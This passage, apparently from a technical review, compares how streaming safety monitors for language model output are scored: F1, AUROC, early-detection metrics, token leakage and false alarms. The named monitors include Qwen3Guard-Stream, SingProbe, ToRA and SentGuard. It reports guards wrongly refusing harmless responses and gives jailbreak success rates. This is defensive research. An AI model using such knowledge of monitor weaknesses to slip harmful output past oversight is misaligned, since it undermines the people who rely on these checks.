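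The bootstrap fails when a test contains no false alarms, because every draw also contains none and the interval runs from zero to zero. The tester can instead use the formula for the minimum number of harmless examples. For four conversations, it gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%, at 95% confidence.

### A trade-off measured on StreamGuard

Kavumba and colleagues measured a trade-off between early stops and false alarms by changing StreamGuard's training instead of its threshold. The standard version is trained to predict the mean harm score of the sampled continuations, and the others the maximum, the minimum, the median or a mean based on a Beta distribution. The on-time rates below are for response_loc, and the false positives are for XSTest-Resp, a set of harmless responses that resemble harmful ones.

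| Training target | Stopped on time | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Mean (standard) | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Beta mean | 90.3% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Median | 90.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Minimum | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

With the maximum, a single harmful continuation makes a partial response count as dangerous, so the monitor learns to fire at weaker signs. It stops about 20 more of the 813 harmful responses on time, but its false-positive rate rises by 2.3 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the traffic. If 0.2% of responses are harmful and 1% are harmless but as difficult as those in XSTest-Resp, the maximum version interrupts about five more harmless responses for each additional harmful response it stops on time.

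The minimum version is not a sensible trade-off, because it stops far fewer responses on time than the standard version and its false-positive rate is only 0.4 points lower. The Beta-mean version does better on both measures.

Each version contributes only one point, so these results do not form a threshold curve. An operator might get the maximum version's results simply by lowering the standard version's threshold. Kavumba and colleagues also varied how many positions in each response had a training target. Seven of these versions had false-positive rates between those of the mean and maximum versions, and their on-time rates were all within half a point of the straight line between the two. This suggests that different training choices move StreamGuard along much the same trade-off instead of improving it, though only a threshold sweep of each version could confirm this.

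The published error ranges cover variation across three training runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of test responses. For the standard version's on-time rate, the published range is ±0.2 points, while the standard error from sampling 813 responses is about 0.9 points. The false-positive rates are probably even less certain, because the rates from single training runs are consistent with a set of 368 harmless responses, in which 2.3 points is only eight or nine responses.

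*HaloGuard 2.0* measures its trade-off in F1 instead of false alarms. For each point of F1 lost, using the retrained model alone gains about five points of recall on harm that starts partway through a response. But F1 falls both when a monitor misses more harm and when it raises more false alarms, so the F1 loss doesn't show how many more harmless responses the guard stops. On the developers' 332 matched pairs of harmful and harmless answers, the original guard fired on both answers in 45.8% of pairs and on only the harmful one in 13.9%. It therefore caught 59.7% of the harmful answers and stopped 45.8% of the harmless ones, which is not much better than a guard that reads only the prompt and so stops equal shares of both.

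### ERDE

Other fields have tried to combine speed and accuracy in a single number. In early risk detection, a system reads a person's social media posts in order and tries to recognize a problem such as depression as soon as possible. In 2016, Losada and Crestani, in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, proposed the early risk detection error (ERDE), which gives each person one of four costs:

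- c_fp for a false alarm
- c_fn for a miss
- c_tp × lc(k) for a correct alarm after k posts
- 0 for correctly staying silent

The delay factor is

lc(k) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)),

where o acts as a deadline. The factor is near 0 for alarms well before the deadline, 0.5 at the deadline and near 1 a few posts later. ERDE is the average cost over all the people in the test, so lower is better. Losada and Crestani suggest setting c_fn to 1 and c_fp to the share of positive cases. Where a late alarm is as bad as none, they also set c_tp to 1.

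For A and B, k can stand for the detection delay in tokens. Half of the eight responses are harmful, so c_fp is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75 and a deadline of 5 tokens, A's three catches add 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95 to the total error, and its miss adds 1. Its ERDE is 2.95/8, or 0.37.

| Deadline | A at threshold 0.75 | B at threshold 0.75 | B at threshold 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
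| 50 tokens | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 120 tokens | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

If A's default threshold is 0.75 and B's is 0.55, A scores better with a deadline of 5 or 50 tokens. B scores better with a deadline of 120, because all of its alarms then count as prompt and its one false alarm is penalized less than A's miss. When both use the same threshold, A never scores worse than B.

The same reversal happened in a real competition. Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of eRisk 2021*, report results for a task in which systems tried to identify 164 pathological gamblers among 2,348 social media users. Two of the submitted systems compare as follows:

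| System | Precision | Recall | ERDE, deadline 5 posts | ERDE, deadline 50 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAI 0 | 0.138 | 0.988 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| UNSL 2 | 0.586 | 0.939 | 0.073 | 0.020 |

RELAI 0 has the best score of all the entries with the 5-post deadline, but its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 46% of the users who were not gamblers, compared with about 5% for UNSL 2. RELAI 0 typically raised its correct alarms after one post, while UNSL 2 needed 11. If c_fp equals the share of gamblers (7%), the score penalizes one late catch as much as 14 false alarms. An operator of a streaming monitor could not accept that trade-off, because harmless responses vastly outnumber harmful ones.

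*Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) shows that ERDE can give almost the same score to a system that finds every depressed user and one that misses most of them. In an earlier eRisk competition, systems received each person's posts in ten chunks of up to 200 posts each. With a deadline of 5 posts, a system that perfectly identified all 52 depressed users after the first chunk would score 10.60%, while one that caught only the 18 with short chunks would score 10.61%. The other 34 had written so much that even an alarm after the first chunk counted as almost a miss.

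The paper proposes replacing the number of posts read with the percentage of each person's posts read so far. Parapar and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance how much a person will write. A replay evaluation avoids this problem because the tester has the complete response, but a percentage still makes the same delay look shorter in a longer response.

*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests a separate deadline for each user. For language model output, the natural deadline would be the token that makes a harmful response usable. This would suit harmful instructions better than a fixed deadline, but annotators would have to label that token in every response.

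### Latency-weighted F1

Sadeque, Xu and Bethard (2018), in *Measuring the Latency of Depression Detection in Social Media*, proposed a score that penalizes delay more gradually. In the version that Parapar and colleagues use, a correct alarm after k posts has the penalty

penalty(k) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(k − 1))),

and the final score is

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × (1 − median penalty over the correct alarms).

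An alarm at the first post has no penalty, so a perfect system scores 1. The constant p controls how fast the penalty grows. The eRisk organizers set it to 0.0078, which gives a penalty of 0.5 after about 142 posts.

At a threshold of 0.75, A and B both have an F1 of 0.857. With delays measured in tokens and the same p, A's median delay of 6 reduces its latency-weighted score to 0.84, and B's median delay of 60 reduces its score to 0.66. At a threshold of 0.55, B's F1 rises to 0.889, but its latency-weighted score is still only about 0.66. If p is 0.0005 instead, B at 0.55 scores 0.87, slightly above A's 0.86 at 0.75.

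That value of p could easily arise in practice. Sadeque and colleagues chose p so that the penalty reached 0.5 at the median number of posts per user. A tester who applied this method to responses with a median length of about 2,200 tokens would get a p of 0.0005. Adding long responses to a test set can therefore change which monitor ranks higher on short responses.

In the gambling task, UNSL 2 scored 0.693 and RELAI 0 scored 0.243. Most of that gap comes from F1, since UNSL 2's median delay of 11 posts lowers its score by only 4%. Delay did change the order of four systems from another team, EFE. The EFE system with the highest F1 (0.382) needed a median of 31 posts and scored 0.337, below the 0.342 of the system with the lowest F1 (0.356), which needed 11.

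*Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* also criticizes this score for using the absolute number of posts even though users write very different amounts. Sadeque and colleagues originally included misses in the delay, but Parapar and colleagues leave them out, arguing that a miss produces no alarm and so has no delay. Misses still reduce F1 by lowering recall.

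### The harmonic mean of earliness and accuracy

Researchers who classify time series, such as sensor readings, often want a label before the series ends. They call the average share of the series read before the decision "earliness", so a lower value means an earlier decision. A common score is the harmonic mean

HM = 2 × accuracy × (1 − earliness) / (accuracy + 1 − earliness).

*TEASER* (2019) describes it as a popular choice, and *FETERS* (2026) uses it in tests on 93 datasets.

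This score suits streaming monitors badly, because a monitor has to read every harmless response to the end. At a threshold of 0.75, A and B both classify seven of the eight responses correctly, so their accuracy is 0.875. A reads 12%, 13% and 14% of the three responses it catches and all of the other five, which gives an earliness of 0.674 and an HM of 0.48. B's earliness is 0.775 and its HM is 0.36. A useless monitor that fires at the first token of every response has an accuracy of only 0.5, but it gets the highest HM, 0.67, because each false alarm lowers its earliness, which is 0.005.

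Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, also describe a weighted version, in which lower is better:

CF = α × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − α) × earliness.

On the eight responses, A beats the always-firing monitor only if α is above 0.64. With equal weights, the always-firing monitor wins again.

Developers of language model monitors do not seem to have adopted any of these three scores. Yu and colleagues, for example, report Detection@K, the mean first detection sentence, the streaming false-positive rate and F1 on full responses separately. Separate figures are less convenient than a single ranking, but they show whether a monitor gains speed by stopping more harmless responses.

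Renault and colleagues regard the harmonic mean and CF as substitutes for the average cost, which adds the cost of wrong decisions to the cost of delay. They recommend testing each method over a range of costs, and they allow the cost of delay to depend on the true class. A streaming monitor needs this option, since reading a harmless response to the end costs the user nothing. Its average cost per response would be

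p × c_L × mean leakage + (1 − p) × c_F × false-alarm rate,

where p is again the share of harmful responses, c_L is the cost of one leaked harmful token and c_F is the cost of interrupting one harmless response. Both measurements can be read off the leakage curve if its false-alarm rate counts responses. An operator can then insert its own costs and find the cheapest threshold for each monitor, without relying on a constant that someone else chose for a different test set.

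## Whether the ranking of monitors changes

Few papers publish the leakage curves that an operator needs to compare monitors by cost. Most give batch scores, which measure how well a monitor classifies finished responses. An operator can safely choose a monitor by these scores only if the monitors that score best also stop harmful responses soonest.

Adding a fourth monitor, D, to the earlier example produces a complete reversal. D scores the four harmless responses exactly as A and B do. On each harmful response, its score stays near zero until the 120th harmful token, then jumps to 0.95. This ranks every harmful response above every harmless one, so D's AUROC is 1.

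| Monitor | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.75 | Mean leakage at 0.75 | Mean leakage with an 80-token buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.86 | 49.5 | 45 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.86 | 90 | 45 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 120 | 40 |

None of the three raises a false alarm at this threshold. D has the best batch scores, but it also leaks the most if the service displays tokens immediately. Because D never misses a harmful response, it leaks less than A with a buffer of more than 75 tokens. D is also the better choice if the token that makes a response usable comes after the 120th harmful token, because D always stops before that token, while A lets one response finish.

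The Epic Sepsis Model, a medical detector, scored well overall but warned late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a paper on token-level alarms, cites a study of the model by Kamran and colleagues. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 over those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Over those made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model seems to have reacted partly to the clinicians' suspicions.

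### Why a published order can change

When two monitors swap places between a batch test and a streaming test, there are three possible causes:

- **Threshold.** The monitors may have similar curves but operate at different points on them. Setting both to the same false-alarm rate would remove the difference.
- **Curve.** One monitor may really leak less than the other at the same false-alarm rate, as A does compared with D when there is no buffer.
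- **Test.** The two tests may use different labels or different alarm rules.

Changing a monitor's threshold can greatly change how much it catches, but only a difference in curves is a reason to prefer one monitor over another. Kavumba and colleagues ran the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream with its default decisions, and it caught 90.4% of the 813 harmful responses in response_loc. On the same responses, it caught 84.7% when Zibakhsh and colleagues set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation responses, and 61.0% when they lowered that limit to 1%. This 29-point range is more than twice the largest gap between any two monitors that Zibakhsh and colleagues compared at the same limit.

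Some papers also use different thresholds for the two tests of a single monitor. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images, interrupts 95.0% of harmful answers when it reads them one sentence at a time. According to the paper, the threshold for this result is meant for early interception, and an operator with a strict limit on false positives would use a different threshold and catch fewer harmful answers. Readers therefore can't combine the 95.0% with the false-positive rate from the strict setting.

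### Training labels inside the response

An experiment with ToRA, the adapter that shares the generator's weights, provides the clearest evidence that batch scores can hide a difference in curves. Zibakhsh and colleagues trained one version only on the label at the last token of each response, and another also on labels at 128 randomly chosen positions inside each response. They labelled all of these positions safe in harmless responses. In harmful responses, they used Qwen3Guard-Stream to locate the onset and labelled the positions from there onwards unsafe. Qwen3Guard-Stream found an onset in 88.4% of the harmful training responses.

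ToRA's response F1 stayed at about 81.5 with the extra labels. But with at most 5% of harmless validation responses flagged, the share of harmful responses that ToRA caught while reading token by token rose from 19.9% to 83.5%. The generator, the training responses and the false-alarm limit were the same, so the improvement must come from a difference in the curves. The results are averages over three training runs, but all used the same small generator.

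This is likely because ToRA's response F1 depends only on the score at the last token. Training on last tokens alone doesn't constrain the earlier scores, so harmless responses can have high peaks in the middle. To keep false alarms under 5%, the threshold has to be above most of those peaks, and few harmful responses then reach it.

A batch test could have revealed this problem if it had used the highest score in each response instead of the last one. It could not have revealed the long delay of the pilot version described earlier, which had no onset labels but caught about as many harmful responses. Zibakhsh and colleagues presumably trained the pilot by giving every sampled position the label of the whole response. If so, labeling positions within the response made the monitor usable token by token, and adding onset labels made it fast.

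### ToRA, a guard and a probe at equal limits

Zibakhsh and colleagues also compared ToRA with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream and with SingProbe, a probe on the generator's hidden states. They calibrated all three on the same 1,703 harmless responses:

| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response F1, eight benchmarks | 80.4 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| **5% limit:** harmful responses caught | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
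| First flag inside the marked sentence | 77.1% | 61.5% | 75.6% |
| Median delay when caught | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Harmless BeaverTails responses flagged | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| **1% limit:** harmful responses caught | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| First flag inside the marked sentence | 43.3% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| Median delay when caught | 17 tokens | 12 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| Harmless BeaverTails responses flagged | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

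The order of ToRA and Qwen3Guard-Stream depends on whether they are ranked by F1 or by the share caught, but the gaps are too small to mean much. With 813 responses, the standard error of each detection rate is between 1.3 and 1.7 points. SingProbe is last on both measures.

The two leaders, ToRA and Qwen3Guard-Stream, differ by only one point in F1 but more in speed. At the 1% limit, ToRA caught 59.5% of harmful responses, and it caught half of these, or about 30% of all harmful responses, within roughly 8 tokens of the onset. Qwen3Guard-Stream took 17 tokens to catch the same share. SingProbe's median of 12 tokens is also shorter than Qwen3Guard-Stream's, but it excludes many more missed responses.

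Using equal limits for both monitors rules out the threshold as the cause of the difference, at least on the calibration text, but the alarm rule could still contribute. Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two unsafe tokens in a row to raise an alarm, while ToRA needs only one high score, and Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. The two-token rule could plausibly account for the gap between 5 and 7 tokens at the 5% limit. The 9-token gap at the 1% limit is harder to explain this way, but only a test with the same rule for both monitors would show whether the rule is responsible.

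Zibakhsh and colleagues also tested the monitors on harmless BeaverTails responses held out from calibration. At the 5% setting, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 8.6% of these and SingProbe 4.8%, so the two had different false-alarm rates on this text. Raising Qwen3Guard-Stream's threshold until it also flagged 4.8% would reduce the share of harmful responses it caught to an estimated 71% with linear interpolation between its two settings, or about 75% with interpolation on a logarithmic false-alarm axis. SingProbe caught 71.8%, so its 13-point deficit would shrink to a few points or disappear. Under the stricter limit a gap would remain, because the same calculation gives SingProbe only 53% to 55% at the false-alarm rate where Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 61.0%. The choice of harmless text for calibration can therefore determine whether two monitors look very different or almost the same.

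### A different order on SingStreamBench

Zibakhsh and colleagues found SingProbe clearly ahead on SingStreamBench, with a response-level AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.945 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 0.928 for ToRA. They point out that the same language model labelled the benchmark's onsets and SingProbe's training data.

That overlap matters less here because a response-level AUROC depends only on whether each response is labeled harmful, not on the onsets. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, three language models had to agree on the labels of the original responses, and people then checked the 210 examples in the core set. One of the three models was Kimi-K2.6, which also marked the onsets and helped label the training data, so SingProbe may still have some advantage.

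The benchmark's composition is another possible explanation. Some examples pair a harmful request with a safe refusal, and others put a disclaimer or background information before the harmful part. Some combine one harmful question with up to three harmless ones, and others start with an opening that led to harm elsewhere but continue it safely. A monitor that reacts mainly to the prompt or the topic will raise false alarms on the refusals and the safe continuations. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports such a reaction in an intermediate version of its guard. At the first token, the guard's average score was 0.59 for harmless responses that it went on to flag and 0.24 for those that it did not. The paper attributes this gap to the prompt.

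In response_loc, by contrast, every response is harmful, and 91% are harmful from the first sentence. SingProbe may well be worse at recognising ordinary harmful answers but better at ignoring harmless text in a harmful context. An operator would need to know which situation is more common in its traffic, because neither ranking holds for both.

### Guards that judge finished responses

Yu and colleagues tested general guards alongside SentGuard, their own sentence-level monitor. Each guard read every response twice, once as a whole and once one sentence at a time. A harmless response counted as a false positive if the guard flagged it after any sentence. On StreamSafe, three of the guards have almost the same F1 on finished responses but behave very differently on unfinished ones:

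| Monitor | F1, finished responses | Caught within two sentences | Caught within six sentences | Harmless responses stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8 | 31% | 89% | 7% |
| WildGuard-7B | 95.4 | 62% | 93% | 45% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 95.3 | 52% | 95% | 45% |
| SentGuard | 98.7 | 90% | 99.8% | about 5% |

(The last figure for SentGuard follows from its published average over five benchmarks.)

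Testing Qwen3Guard only on finished responses would miss most of its false alarms. The StreamSafe test set has 517 harmful and 683 harmless responses. Qwen3Guard's F1 of 95.3 on the finished responses means it raised at most about 51 false alarms, or 7.5% of the harmless responses. When it judged the same responses after every sentence, it stopped 45% of the harmless ones. StreamSafe responses include the model's reasoning, and reasoning that discusses a harmful request before declining it probably looks dangerous until the refusal appears.

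Qwen3Guard also does worse at early detection than GPT-5.5 combined with random stopping. Suppose an operator used GPT-5.5 and stopped a random 41% of all responses after the first sentence. This would stop 45% of harmless responses, as Qwen3Guard does, but catch 59% of harmful ones within two sentences, compared with Qwen3Guard's 52%. Random stopping would therefore add more to GPT-5.5's early catches than the 21 points by which Qwen3Guard leads it. WildGuard catches 62%, only slightly more than the random policy. GPT-5.5 ranks last of the three on early detection alone, but that may be only because it raises alarms least readily.

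SentGuard does best in every column, but Yu and colleagues trained it on the training part of StreamSafe, which gives it an advantage there. Results on BeaverTails, an outside benchmark, are more informative. On finished responses, SentGuard ranks fourth with an F1 of 81.2, behind Qwen3Guard (84.3), WildGuard (83.8) and GPT-5.5 (81.8). But it caught 83.5% of harmful responses within two sentences, more than any of those three. It also stopped fewer harmless responses, 7.9% compared with between 14% and 25% for the other three. A lower threshold can't explain both improvements, so SentGuard seems to offer a better trade-off between catching harmful responses early and stopping harmless ones on this benchmark.

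The alarm rules complicate the comparison with F1. SentGuard can label a text safe, uncertain or unsafe, and in the streaming tests Yu and colleagues mainly count "uncertain" as unsafe. If only "unsafe" counted as a flag for the F1 figures, the two tests used different thresholds for the same monitor.

### Was it the training or the threshold?

Yu and colleagues also trained SentGuard on finished responses only, to find out how much the partial responses in its training data contributed:

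| Test set | Training data | Caught in first sentence | Within two sentences | Within four sentences | Mean first detection sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | finished responses only | 53.9% | 61.3% | 70.8% | 8.87 |
| WildGuardTest | finished and partial | 83.5% | 88.7% | 92.6% | 2.58 |
| StreamSafe | finished responses only | 49.9% | 66.9% | 91.3% | 2.15 |
| StreamSafe | finished and partial | 54.6% | 89.8% | 96.3% | 1.68 |

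They argue that a shift in the threshold does not fully explain the gains, because the gains persist at later sentences. But a lower threshold can also raise the share of harmful outputs caught within any number of sentences.

The comparison gives a false-positive rate only for the final version, which stops 4.5% of harmless responses on WildGuardTest, so it doesn't show whether the threshold explains the 27-point gain within two sentences. The improvement is real if the version trained on finished responses stopped about as many harmless responses or more, but if it stopped hardly any, the threshold could account for much of the gain. A looser threshold can have an effect of similar size, since Qwen3Guard-Stream gained nearly 24 points in the ToRA tests when its false-alarm limit rose from 1% to 5%.

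The training procedure makes a real improvement plausible. For each harmless response, Yu and colleagues added one early partial response, labelled safe. For harmful responses, they added up to two partial responses ending before the first unsafe sentence, labelled safe, and up to three ending just after the transition to unsafe content, labelled unsafe. These examples train the guard on when not to flag a response as well as when to flag one, so they should not simply make it more sensitive.

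### Probes that differ only in their training objective

The *SingProbe Technical Report* contains a better-controlled comparison. It tests four probes that had the same training data, architecture and generator (Ling-3.0-flash) and differed only in training objective. One averaged the loss evenly over all tokens, and the other three used the objectives of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Kelp and SingProbe, respectively. The table gives averages over SingStreamBench, a larger version of it, and FineHarm.

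| Training objective | Response-level AUROC | Token-level AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Even average over tokens | 0.974 | 0.923 |

Token-level AUROC is the probability that a random harmful token gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Kelp's objective gives the best result for whole responses and the worst for tokens. The choice of threshold can't explain this, since AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and all four probes were scored against the same labels.

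Kelp's training objective may explain this. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, it pushes the scores of the first ten tokens towards "harmless" and those of the last ten towards the response's own label. In between, it rewards scores that rarely change and never fall. It doesn't specify where the scores should rise, so a probe can satisfy it even if they rise only well after the onset.

On FineHarm alone, the four probes are within 0.002 of one another on the response measure and within 0.01 on the token measure. The change in order comes from the two SingStreamBench sets, which were designed to include harmless text before the harm. A test set in which harm starts immediately would probably not have shown the change.

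However, a low token-level AUROC doesn't prove that a probe fires late. If a score jumps to 0.95 at the first harmful token and then drops to zero, the monitor stops the response at once, but the low scores on the remaining harmful tokens reduce the AUROC. The SingProbe developers also implemented the rival objectives themselves and may have tuned their own more carefully.

With ordinary last-token training, Li, Wu and colleagues' probe had a last-token F1 of 0.843 but an any-token F1 of only 0.509 on responses to WildGuard prompts. Adding Kelp's objective barely changed last-token F1, at 0.846, but raised any-token F1 to 0.833. On responses to S-Eval prompts, both scores were about 0.90 without Kelp's objective and about 0.93 with it, so the gap between the two scores depends on the data.

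On WildGuard, the probe DSA:RTB scored higher than the probe DSA:PLR when only the last token counted (0.690 to 0.241), but lower under the any-token rule (0.458 to 0.498). The probes' thresholds may explain this reversal. On a third benchmark, both probes have the same any-token F1, 0.7097, and a third probe, ShieldHead, has 0.7096. A monitor that flagged every response would get this score if 55% of the responses were harmful. The three scores were almost as close on a fourth benchmark, so the probes were probably flagging nearly every response. A threshold that works for one decision at the last token is likely to be far too low when hundreds of tokens can each trigger an alarm. Recalibrating the probes might have separated their scores again.

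### Where the order holds

Batch and streaming rankings often agree. When Yu and colleagues tested monitors on finished responses from WildGuardTest, SentGuard had an F1 score of 80.0, followed by Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen (77.2), WildGuard (75.3) and GPT-5.5 (74.4). They rank in the same order by how few harmless responses they stop, and by how many harmful responses they catch within two sentences, except that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard tie. Kelp has the highest last-token and any-token F1 scores on all four of its developers' benchmarks. Gao's audit of agent probes found a reversal on AgentDojo, but on 762 new requests in its refusal test, the two monitors that used hidden states had higher AUROCs than the others and also detected more at a 5% false-alarm limit.

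Rankings by batch score and by leaked tokens should agree when monitors differ greatly in how many harmful responses they miss, because a missed response leaks every harmful token. At a threshold of 0.75, misses account for 45 of A's 49.5 leaked tokens. A monitor that missed two of the four harmful responses would leak at least 90, no matter how quickly it stopped the other two. Batch scores measure misses well, so they can identify monitors that are clearly worse.

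F1 scores are much less useful for choosing among the leading monitors. Across their five benchmarks, Yu and colleagues report an average F1 of 88.7 for SentGuard, 88.5 for Qwen3Guard and 88.3 for WildGuard. On average, SentGuard catches 90% of harmful responses within two sentences, compared with 78% for Qwen3Guard and 80% for WildGuard, and stops 7% of harmless ones, compared with 19% and 22%. A developer who chose SentGuard for its F1 lead of a few tenths of a point would have been lucky that it also did best on these two measures.

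Even a clear lead in F1 doesn't guarantee that a monitor catches more harm. The retrained HaloGuard had a lower F1 but caught far more of the harm that starts partway through a response.

### Tests by people without a stake

Most of this evidence comes from developers testing their monitors against rivals, and their own monitors usually score best on the measure they emphasise. Their comparisons of two monitors that other people built are more trustworthy.

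Qwen3Guard-Stream and SingProbe, for example, rank differently in two papers. In the ToRA paper, Qwen3Guard-Stream had both the higher F1, 80.4 to 77.6, and the higher share caught. The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives SingProbe the higher average F1, 87.3 to 84.9 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. Both results can be correct because SingProbe was attached to different generators. For the ToRA paper, Zibakhsh and colleagues used one with only 0.6 billion parameters, while SingProbe's developers used the much stronger Ling-3.0-flash. A probe depends on the quality of the hidden states it reads, so its rank can change with the generator even if the guard and the text stay the same.

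Two teams outside Qwen have compared Qwen3Guard-Gen, which judges complete text, with Qwen3Guard-Stream. *FreoStream* tested the 0.6-billion-parameter versions on new responses from GPT-4o. Jailbreak attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time with the Gen version and 17.2% with the streaming version. Harmless requests were wrongly refused 17.1% of the time with the Gen version and 28.4% with the streaming version. On responses from DeepSeek-R1, the streaming version also had fewer successful attacks and more wrongful refusals.

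Yu and colleagues found the reverse with the 8-billion-parameter versions. On WildGuardTest, the Gen version caught 71% of harmful responses within two sentences and stopped 7.9% of harmless ones, while the streaming version caught 53% and stopped 4.0%. Model size may play a part, but a more obvious explanation is how the teams ran the Gen version. *FreoStream* ran it once on each finished response, while Yu and colleagues ran it after every sentence, which gave it many more chances to raise both correct and false alarms. In both tests, the version that flagged more harm also flagged more harmless text, so neither test shows that one version has a better trade-off between catching harm and raising false alarms.

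Independent measurements of timing are rarer. *NExT-Guard* includes Qwen3Guard-Stream in its timing study, but the paper also promotes a rival monitor. The Qwen team reports that nearly 86.0% of its monitor's first flags fall inside the marked sentence, while Zibakhsh and colleagues measured 77.1% for the smallest version at a 5% limit. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the thresholds were different and the model sizes may have been too.

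### What a replay can't show

Nearly all of these results come from replay evaluation. *ADTGuard*, for example, measures streaming F1 by having the monitor read stored benchmark responses in order. Replay by itself changes little, because a monitor that only stops the output sees the same tokens it would see live. Zibakhsh and colleagues compared their faster offline scoring with the real decoding process and found that detection rates differed by at most 0.1 points.

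The stored text is a bigger limitation, because many benchmark responses come from older or uncensored models and the generator an operator wants to protect might never write them. This matters most for probes, since the generator's hidden states may differ between reading another model's text and writing its own. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore built their benchmark, StreamGuardBench, from responses by the ten models they wanted to protect. They also trained Kelp on one model's responses and tested it on another's. For Qwen3-8B, training on responses from the closely related Qwen3-14B worked nearly as well as training on its own. Training on responses from Llama-3.1-8B worked notably worse, with the largest losses in any-token F1. A test on another model's text could therefore rank a probe and a text-reading guard in the wrong order.

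A test can use the right generator and still not measure leakage. When Li, Wu and colleagues tested Kelp as a defence, the share of harmful responses fell from 16.5% to 3.1% with a verdict at the last token, and to 2.0% with the any-token rule. But they replaced each flagged response with a refusal, as if the user had seen none of it. A live service that displays tokens immediately would already have shown the user everything generated before the alarm.

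The SingProbe developers ran their probe while the generator was writing and compared it with three other detectors on new responses to prompts from HarmBench, WildGuard and XSTest. SingProbe had the highest average F1 of the four (0.645) when the generator was Ling-3.0-flash, but the lowest (0.473) when it was the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny. On stored responses from Ling-3.0-tiny, its average F1 had been about the same as that of two of the other detectors.

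This change in order is only suggestive, because nobody labelled the new responses by hand. Each detector was scored against the majority vote of the other three, so the four were graded against different answers, and a detector that flagged harm the others missed was marked wrong. Harmful responses were also rare, which makes F1 sensitive to a few disagreements. Without marked onsets, the test can't measure how soon after harm began each detector fired. A live test of delay would need people to mark where harm begins in newly generated text. The generator would also have to finish every response in the background, because a response stopped by a premature alarm may never reach the harmful part.
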